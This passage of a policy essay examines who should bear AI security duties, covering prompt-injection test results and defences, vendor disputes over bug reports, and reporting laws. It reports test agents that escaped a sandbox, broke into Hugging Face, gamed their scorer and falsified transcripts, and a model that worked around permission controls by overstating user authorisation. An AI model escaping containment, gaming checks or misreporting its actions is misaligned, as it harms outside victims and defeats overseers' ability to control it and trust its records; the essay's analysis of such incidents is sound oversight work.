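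These examples count against detailed requirements more than against rules in general. A duty to protect model weights from theft, or to give a system no more access than it needs, would have made sense in 2021 and probably still will in 2031. The EU tries to combine lasting duties with technical detail by putting the duties in the law and the detail in codes and standards, which it can replace more easily. Drafting the code of practice took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants.

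The drawback of this speed is that whoever writes the detail has a lot of influence over what the law requires. Most members of the European committee that drafts the AI standards come from industry. When the code of practice was nearly finished, critics complained that several American developers had privileged access and too much influence on the final text. European companies therefore have to follow binding rules that other companies partly wrote, although anyone can read those rules.

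Another weakness of slow legislation is that a rule can change before it applies, as the 2026 postponement shows. A software firm that prepared early for the original date spent money that its less diligent competitors saved, so it may be slower to prepare next time.

### Whether voluntary promises hold

The companies' earlier promises to the White House are a partial test of voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made commitments to the Biden administration, and nine others joined later. One commitment was to protect unreleased model weights against theft, including by insiders. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was about half the available points, and OpenAI had the highest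 score, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get the same zero as a company with no security. Some secrecy is also reasonable, since a detailed description of a company's defenses would help attackers. The study therefore shows that, two years later, outsiders could not tell whether 11 companies had kept their promise, but it does not show that the companies broke it. External auditors could tell the public without revealing the details if they were free to publish an overall verdict, but the accord does not require companies to allow that.

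OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the 24 model providers that have signed the EU's code of practice. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the AI Act, yet a year later its chief executive reportedly drafted the White House accord. Both documents provide for outside evaluation, but only the code requires signatories to report to the AI Office on each of their most capable models and to hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable. Meta's choice suggests that companies accept outside scrutiny more easily when the results stay inside the company, though one company's choice is thin evidence.

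Some American commitments are even harder to check. A White House meeting with the largest developers in August 2026 produced a voluntary framework for reviewing their most advanced models, but the government kept its contents private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies objected. In September, a group of policy advocates asked Trump to release the framework, arguing that a process that gives the government priority access to frontier models should be public (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the framework stays private, a business choosing between two models cannot find out what either developer promised.

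## Which party can prevent a failure at the lowest cost

Somebody has to choose which company carries a security duty, whether the duty comes from a statute or a promise. Economists of law usually suggest the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Developers and deployers each have some cheap safeguards that the other lacks, so both sides in the dispute over who should be responsible can appeal to this idea.

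The idea comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar who wanted to replace the search for fault with simpler rules of strict liability. *Guido Calabresi on Torts* (Pardolesi and Tassone) describes his aim as keeping down the combined cost of accidents, precautions against them, losses that fall on people who cannot spread them, and running the courts. Under negligence, a judge has to decide whether a precaution was worth taking. A well-known American formula from 1947 compares its cost with the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposed that the judge instead decide which party was in the best position to make that comparison and act on it, and make that party pay for the loss.

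Their test therefore depends on what a party knows as well as what prevention would cost it. A model developer might be able to prevent the online shop's address leak in an afternoon. But if it doesn't see the conversations or know about the shop's database, it cannot weigh the risk of a leak against the work of preventing one.

Pardolesi and Tassone describe a Venice court that reasoned this way in 2003, after a schoolgirl fell against the glass wall of a gym. The court made the school authority pay because it could control the danger and buy stronger glass, whereas the pupil could only have given up gym class. The hundred customers whose addresses leaked are in much the same position as the pupil. But the school authority was the only party the court could have held liable, while the shop, its software firm and the model developer could all have done something about the leak.

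### When two parties can each reduce the harm

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses drivers and pedestrians to explain why shared prevention is hard to arrange. A driver chooses how carefully to drive and how many miles to go. Each mile causes an expected loss to pedestrians, which falls as the driver takes more care. Society does best when the driver's gain from driving, after the trouble of taking care, exceeds pedestrians' total expected losses by as much as possible. A strictly liable driver pays for those losses and so aims for the same result. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care pays nothing, so they ignore those losses and drive too much. For an AI company, "miles" might be the number of customers it sells a model to.

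Pedestrians can prevent accidents too. If drivers paid for every injury, pedestrians would have no financial reason to look before crossing. The law can get them to look by refusing compensation to careless pedestrians, but they will still walk along busy roads more than they should. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm leads both drivers and pedestrians to behave as they should, because each would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible. He adds that a second policy could help, such as a tax on driving alongside a negligence rule.

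The same difficulty arises with AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand businesses use one model and that each has a 5% chance every year of a security failure costing it $1 million. The developer could spend $2 million on a fix that takes one percentage point off every customer's risk. Each deployer could spend $5,000 on limiting what its system can access, which takes off three points. If the effects add up, the yearly costs are:

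| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Developer only | $2 million | $40 million | $42 million |
| Deployers only | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |
| Both | $7 million | $10 million | $17 million |

A court that had to name a single least-cost avoider would name the deployers, who can prevent $30 million of losses by spending $5 million. But the developer could prevent another $10 million by spending $2 million, so relying on the deployers alone forgoes a net saving of $8 million a year.

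If the developer must compensate every deployer in full, it will make its fix, but no deployer will spend $5,000 on access limits to reduce a loss that the developer pays for. The total cost is then $42 million. The developer could try to require access limits by contract, since they would save it $30 million. Shavell assumes that such bargains cost too much to make. A developer already has a contract with each direct customer, so adding a condition would cost little, but checking a thousand databases for compliance would be expensive.

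If the losses stay with the deployers, each will limit access, because doing so costs $5,000 and cuts its expected loss by $30,000. The developer loses nothing directly by skipping the fix, but it might still make the fix. This would cost $2,000 per customer and be worth $10,000 to each, so the developer could raise its price and profit. But that works only if customers can tell that the model has improved. In Shavell's example, diners know the average risk of food poisoning in their town but cannot tell which kitchens are clean. A restaurant that cleaned up could not charge more for it, so none would clean up. Comparable figures on how often each model obeys hidden instructions would let deployers reward the better developer.

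Splitting the losses could get both the developer and the deployers to act. In this example the developer will make the fix if it bears more than 20% of the losses, and the deployers will limit access if they bear more than about 17%, so an even split would work. Shavell's proof does not rule this out, because both safeguards here are all-or-nothing and each saves several times what it costs. But most real safeguards come in degrees, and a company that bears half the loss will stop spending once another dollar prevents less than two dollars of harm.

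A fault rule could also work. If the developer owes compensation only when it skips the fix, it will make the fix, and the deployers will then limit access because they bear the remaining losses. But the court would have to work out whether the fix existed, what it cost and how much harm it would have prevented, and Calabresi wanted to spare courts that calculation.

The figures leave out the overlap between safeguards, which is common in practice. If the developer's fix removed a fifth of the risk left after the deployers limited access, it would save only $4 million, though that is still twice its cost. The example also puts the loss on the deployer, whereas much of the harm from a data leak falls on the people in the database. The shop has a full incentive to act only if it also loses when they do, whether through the law or damage to its reputation.

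### How often hidden instructions still work

The developer's share of the work of preventing prompt injection depends on how far better training can reduce the problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that training can eliminate it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares it with an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never carries out what a visitor typed. A language model has no such separation because it reads everything as one stream of text.

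David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection thoroughly. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends ordinary software controls that restrict what the system can do. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the job may be unsuitable for a language model. He also warns buyers about any product whose maker claims it can "stop" these attacks.

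OpenAI came to a similar conclusion two weeks later. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about a browser with a built-in agent, compares prompt injection with scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The technology site The Decoder objected that the comparison moves responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise scams whereas only OpenAI can repair its model. OpenAI does give users some of the work, asking them to let the agent use their logged-in accounts only when necessary, to check what they are approving and to give narrow instructions.

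But OpenAI did most of the work it describes. It trained a second model to attack the browser agent, let that model test its attacks in a simulator, and showed it the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked and gave the new version to every Atlas user. No customer could have done this, and it closely resembles the developer's fix in the worked example.

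A large public test suggests that such training makes a big difference. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page, and had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to trick. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how each model family was trained, which the developer decides.

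Developers' models also become more resistant to attack over time. When the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

These rates do not predict how often a real business will suffer an attack. Unlike a stranger writing to the shop, the competitors could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn, so they could not follow up after the agent replied. Several AI companies sponsored the competition and some of their staff co-wrote the paper, though the results do not reflect well on all of them.

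A language model used as a filter may well fail on the same messages as the model it protects. The 44 benchmark attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model tested, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

The setting in which a model works can affect security even more than the choice of model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, recorded no successful attacks in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries rather than 200.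 So some tasks seem to resist almost any number of attempts while others fail after a few, and a business can learn which of its own tasks are vulnerable only by testing them.

Later models resist prompt injection better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark. How the attack arrives still matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when somebody typed the attack into the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, as the shop's delivery note did.

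### Whether limits on the system help

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training is not enough and that builders should also restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering them. Test results for such measures range from complete success to no measurable effect.

The best result comes from *LivePI* (2026), which tested an agent with access to email, private information, firewall controls and cryptocurrency wallets. A two-layer defence based on written policies reduced successful attacks to zero. On a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, it sent only 0.89% of actions for review and blocked 0.11%. But its designers had added seven rules for the environments they were testing, so the result shows what is possible when defenders know exactly what to protect. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combined four measures, including restricted privileges and checks on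 text from outside, in systems where several agents pass messages to one another. Together they cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2% and added about 5% to the running time.

Other attacks are harder to stop. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested seven defences with GPT-5.2, using attacks that plant misleading data instead of the instructions used in an ordinary prompt injection. One defence, which tracks the source of each piece of data and applies rules to what the agent may do with it, still let 23.1% of the attacks succeed. Another, based on randomisation, reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%, and the agent could still complete 83.3% of its normal tasks.

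*INFUSE* (2026) reported the worst results for limits of this kind. It tested two controls on agents' privileges with five models, on 200 combinations of attack and task in each case. Neither control reduced successful attacks by a statistically significant amount, and one cut the agent's usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. Only special training of the model itself helped. The researchers had adapted both controls to their own set-up, and they do not claim that the finding applies to other versions.

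That spread probably depends more on how well the limits fit the job than on whether limits work in principle. A generic control relies on guesses about which actions are suspicious. Someone who knows the business can rule some out, for instance by letting a shop's parcel chatbot read only the logged-in customer's record.

The shop's staff assistant is the hard case, because it needs to read every order and send email. David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. An assistant reading a stranger's message would then lose access to the customer list until it had finished with the message. This would have stopped the theft of the list, but staff could no longer ask the assistant to read a complaint and look up the order in one step. They might have to open the order themselves.

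Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten several that were once reported to stop every attack tested. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) warns that existing benchmarks can create a false sense of security, partly because the attackers in them pursue fixed goals. It still favours limits on the system, even where a model or a person has to make some of the decisions. The limits can replace an attacker's raw text with a few narrow choices, which leaves the decision-maker less room for error.

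Under the least-cost test, prompt injection can be prevented at low cost in two places, the model's training and the limits around the model, and the evidence does not support making either party solely responsible. The worked example also seems too favorable to deployers in one respect, because spending the $5,000 gains the three points only if someone fits the limits to the business.

### Reports that vendors turned down

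A vendor can also dispute that a problem is its responsibility to fix. Most large vendors invite outsiders to report security flaws and publish a scope, which lists the kinds of flaw they will accept. In *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece in Security Boulevard, an employee of a security company writes that AI vendors "almost universally" rejected the flaws his company reported over six to eight months. He says the vendors accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection, browser weaknesses and user error as out of scope. The piece is weak evidence of how common such refusals are, because he names neither the vendors nor the flaws, and his company benefits if businesses worry about both. He concedes that the vendors' position may be technically defensible.

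In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told Anthropic that hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's files to an attacker. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope because it considered the problem a model safety issue, and its documentation already warned users of the risk. Rehberger replied that it was a security flaw because the product's default network settings made the theft possible. A few days later Anthropic agreed that such reports were in scope and said it should not have closed this one.

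The previous month, the security company FireTail had reported that Gemini would act on text that users could not see. Google maintained that this was not a security bug because an attacker could exploit it only through social engineering, which means tricking a person. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude did not have the weakness. If so, a fix was available at a cost three competitors had accepted, and Google could have applied it for all its users at once. Under the least-cost test, Google should have made the fix, whether or not the weakness counted as a security bug under its rules.

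Vendors sometimes have good reason to reject a report. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic examined the examples and found that some had not come from the model and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was denying that the flaw existed, not arguing that somebody else should fix it.

There is also a practical argument for a narrow scope. If no developer can make a model immune to prompt injection, people could keep finding new wordings that work, and a vendor that paid for each one would spend a lot of money confirming a known weakness. Vendors might reasonably limit the scope to reports that identify something they can change outside the model, such as a default permission or a network setting, as Rehberger's report did. If a vendor rejects a report like that, thousands of customers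 each have to discover the problem and change the setting themselves.

### Which party should act on which failure

The party that can prevent a failure at the lowest cost differs between the four kinds of failure. For prompt injection, it also depends on whether the aim is to make attacks rarer or less damaging.

| Failure | Best placed to act | Who else can help cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Model developer | Cloud platform that stores or runs the model |
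| Tampered training data | Whoever trains on the data, usually the model developer | Suppliers of the data |
| Prompt injection: the model obeys | Model developer | Application developer, by keeping untrusted text apart |
| Prompt injection: the damage spreads | Application developer and deployer together | Model developer, through safe defaults in its own products |
| Agent exceeds its permissions | Whoever runs the agent | Model developer, through training and monitoring |

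It is easiest to identify who can prevent a failure when the failure is the theft of a model's weights. A shop that rents the use of a model never holds the weights file, so it can't prevent the theft. A business that keeps its own customised copy has to guard that copy. Once a developer has published a model's weights, theft of those weights is no longer a risk.

Whoever trains a model should be responsible for checking the data used to train it. Only the developer can check the material that went into its original model or keep the records of origin that ETSI's standard requires. But if the shop trains the model further on its support transcripts, the shop should check them, because a malicious customer could have written some of that text and the developer cannot inspect it unless the shop hands it over.

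Setting permissions is mostly the deployer's job, because the shop knows that its chatbot doesn't need to read the whole customer table. But an agent may not respect its limits. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety checks or broken permission controls to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A deployer can reduce this danger by enforcing limits in software that the agent cannot alter, but it cannot train the model to stop working around them. Where the developer runs the agent itself, as in the break-ins of 2026, it has to both enforce the limits and train the model.

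Both camps tend to overlook the small software firm. The shop knows which data is sensitive but may not know how to restrict a database account, while the model developer knows how to build a safer agent but has never seen the shop's database. The software firm knows enough about both the database and the agent to write a restriction, which it can then reuse for its next twenty clients at little extra cost. It was probably the least-cost avoider for the delivery-note attack, provided that the shop told it which records the chatbot needed.

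## Who learns of security failures and whom they must tell

Every way of dividing responsibility depends on somebody discovering a failure and reporting it. The small software firm can repair the shop's chatbot cheaply, but only once it knows that the chatbot leaks. A victim who never hears about a loss cannot sue over it, and a regulator cannot punish a failure it doesn't know about.

In the delivery-note attack, the shop has the chatbot's conversations and could find the leak by reading them. The hundred customers would depend on the shop to tell them. Under EU data protection law, the shop would normally have 72 hours after discovering the leak to inform the data protection authority, and would also have to inform the customers if the leak put them at high risk. If the model's developer heard of the trick, it could warn thousands of other businesses.

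A developer that runs an agent itself holds nearly all the records, and the people the agent harms may not know that an AI company was involved. In 2026 this happened to the AI platform Hugging Face, an Australian government agency and the Philadelphia police.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a closed environment, without many of the safeguards it applies for customers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They used login details left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

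Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May a team noticed an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised, although most were supposed to be isolated from one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. OpenAI reports that the staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and the message board, and they advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. Security staff took it offline and closed the holes they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of that response did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI had much of the information it needed, but that information had not reached the people who could have kept the tests from restarting.

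The main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were or which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

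On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about odd activity on its own network. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The connection was fairly obvious once the companies compared their findings. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. It later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI (2026) said it was notifying the services' owners.

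The alert that led OpenAI to the answer came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own research systems and had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look, and Hugging Face might have had to trace the server's name by itself.

Responsibility is simpler to assign here than in the shop's case, because OpenAI was both the developer and the operator and cannot point to a customer who set up the agents badly. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer and had not agreed to any division of duties. It could not have asked for test results or limited the agents' permissions, because it did not know that the test existed. CoSAI's advice to settle responsibilities by contract cannot help a company outside the chain. Hugging Face was still responsible for its own defences, in the same sense that UPS accepts responsibility for its data, and has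 since closed the flaws that let the agents in, but this does not affect who should have told whom.

Hugging Face, the victim, also did much of the early investigation. It first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. The agents that had attacked it, by contrast, had been running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its programme that gives defenders wider access to its models.

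### Three accounts of the same break-in

OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents had targeted Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, and that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. Both statements turned out to be inaccurate or incomplete.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report disclosing the signals it had missed in May and June. The same day METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick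 it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI also reported in August that most of the agents already had the answers.

If agents only try to steal answers, a company can keep the answers out of reach. Agents that try to fool the scorer may also tamper with the evidence. METR found that these agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Those transcripts are the main record of what happened, so a developer that relies on its logs to inform a victim or a regulator needs logs that its agents cannot alter.

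The published accounts still leave gaps. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI did not release the specific instructions it had given the agents. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than the one Hugging Face, the victim, had published in July. Hugging Face was more open about the weaknesses the agents exploited, and its report included code and evidence from its systems.

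Since the incident, OpenAI has required automatic monitors to check the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. The most serious alerts page a member of staff, who should pause the activity unless someone can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also set clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a test. It calculates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, and the next failure may look different. The new rules on stopping tests may matter more than the better monitors, because staff answered an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue.

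### Medicare and the false police tip

Hugging Face knew within days that somebody had broken in, but Services Australia did not notice a break-in at its Medicare statistics website. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending got into the Australian government site and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

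OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a routine check. The agency's specialists then spent several days confirming the weakness, and the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

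The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI replied that it had notified the organisations concerned and was providing technical information. The criticism of the email seems fair, since a company that can reach a head of government afterwards could have telephoned the agency first. But of the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office learning of it, up to 54 passed before OpenAI noticed anything, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government.

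Anthropic took longer still to notice a failure of its own. It had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model landed on a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police an invented account of seeing someone near the scene. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The notice of the tip went to a spam folder and no detective followed it up. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September.

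Anthropic's models had also filed 20 applications for US visas on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that officials had processed none of them by the time they were discovered. A faulty test keeps running until someone notices the failure, and if Anthropic had noticed the application in May, it could have changed the test before the other 19 and before the police tip. Anthropic disclosed these incidents on 9 October and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

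| Incident | When it happened | When the company recognised it | When the company told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Medicare statistics site | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October |

The Philadelphia police, like Albanese, called the delay unacceptable. But a duty to report incidents on the day of discovery would have cut at most 11 of the 83 days, and about a month in the Medicare case. Most of the delay came before discovery, because nobody was looking, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that period.

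### The demand of 9 October

The same day, the federal task force warned AI companies in a statement quoted by Eastland that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models." Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the White House "now requires disclosure".

A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. The quoted demand also doesn't specify what counts as an incident, whom the company should tell, or whether "immediately" means right after the event or right after its discovery. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents at the leading laboratories. If a company disclosed every incident, serious ones like the Medicare breach would be hard to find among reports of agents opening the wrong web page.

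Before October, American officials mostly had to ask for information about security failures. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them later said that it had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI in August to preserve its records, and those of Alabama and California later issued subpoenas. California has since sued, alleging among other things that OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively. In September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months. The public learned more from these than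 it otherwise would have, but OpenAI chose what to publish.

### What the law requires companies to report

Four laws in Europe and the United States contain reporting duties that bear on AI security.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a product with digital elements | Weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | National cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
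| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Model provider | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System provider; a deployer that finds the incident must alert the provider | Serious incidents | National authority | 15 days at most, and sooner for the gravest | No, not until the postponed rules apply |
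| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | "Critical safety incidents" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |

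The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, so neither the Medicare breach nor the police tip would qualify. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face break-in qualified, because the agents falsified their own records during a test of something else. OpenAI could answer that a hacking test with reduced safeguards was always likely to provoke such deception, and that the risk of catastrophe was low.

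Fortune reported in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which its agents had hijacked a German wiki. California has a reporting law, but it probably did not apply because nobody was hurt. The European Commission received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

Europe's definitions have gaps too. The AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the attack on Hugging Face, and it had intended to keep the test inside a closed environment. The drafters probably did not consider whether the exemption still applies once agents escape. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer has to report a weakness once there is reliable evidence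 that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. An agent that nobody told to attack may not count as a malicious actor. The maker of the software through which OpenAI's agents escaped could then have more time to report the flaw than if a human attacker had exploited it.

These reports also go to authorities rather than to outsiders harmed by an agent. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to inform affected users of the product, but Hugging Face was not a user of OpenAI's test environment. A developer could meet every deadline in the table without telling the victim, although data protection law might require it to do so if the agent had taken personal data from the developer's own records. Adding victims to the list of recipients would be a small change, and probably the most useful one for a company in Hugging Face's position.

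The deadline for reporting an incident usually runs from when the company becomes aware of it. A developer that reviews billions of old test runs will find breaches it then has to report, while one that never looks will have nothing to report and will seem safer. OpenAI's review led to an angry response from a prime minister and a possible criminal inquiry. Rules that punish late reporting could therefore discourage searching unless they also require companies to monitor their agents and keep the records. American aviation regulators reduce the same conflict by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. A similar rule might work for an AI company that finds an old breach, provided that it still has to tell the victim and pay for the damage.

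### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Developers can also learn of failures by letting outsiders look for them. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its employees, and compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave or work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

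METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in shows what outside access can achieve and how a company's terms can limit it. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts that no outsider could otherwise have seen. They corrected the public explanation of why the agents attacked. But OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on its own systems, and how it had investigated and planned to fix the problem. METR could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but not why staff who had seen the message board in May and June let the tests continue. Only OpenAI has answered that second question, which matters more for assigning responsibility.

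OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, OpenAI had cut nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. It also did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and it acknowledged that this had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its findings.

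Such an investigation has some independence, even though the company can refuse to invite the investigators back. METR has published findings its hosts would presumably have preferred not to read. In November it said that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check for themselves who was right.

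The comparison with bank examiners also leaves out that they work for a regulator. A bank cannot ask them to leave, and the regulator can order it to fix problems they find. METR has no comparable protection or power. Anthropic's arrangement is still stronger on paper than the auditors promised in the White House accord, whose findings can stay inside the company.

Even letting evaluators publish freely would do little for the next organisation in Hugging Face's position. A hospital needs a telephone call on the day somebody discovers an agent in its records, more than it needs a careful report two months later. Agreements with embedded evaluators could name the kinds of finding, such as a break-in at another organisation, that they may report directly to the victim and the authorities without first asking the developer. Developers might resist, because an evaluator could raise a false alarm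 or reveal a weakness before anyone had fixed it. Giving the developer a day to report the finding itself, and letting the evaluator report it if the developer does not, would meet most of that objection.

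## Why competition can make companies underinvest in security

A company may launch a product with a weakness it knows about because delaying the launch to fix it would cost the company money, while an attack would mostly hurt other people. Competition can make this worse, since a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Economists have modelled both problems but disagree about how often markets correct them.

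### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a software firm could delay launching an AI agent to test it further. In this invented example, the delay would cost the firm $10 million and cut the chance of a breach from 20% to 5%. A breach would cost the firm $30 million and other people $90 million.

| Expected cost | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
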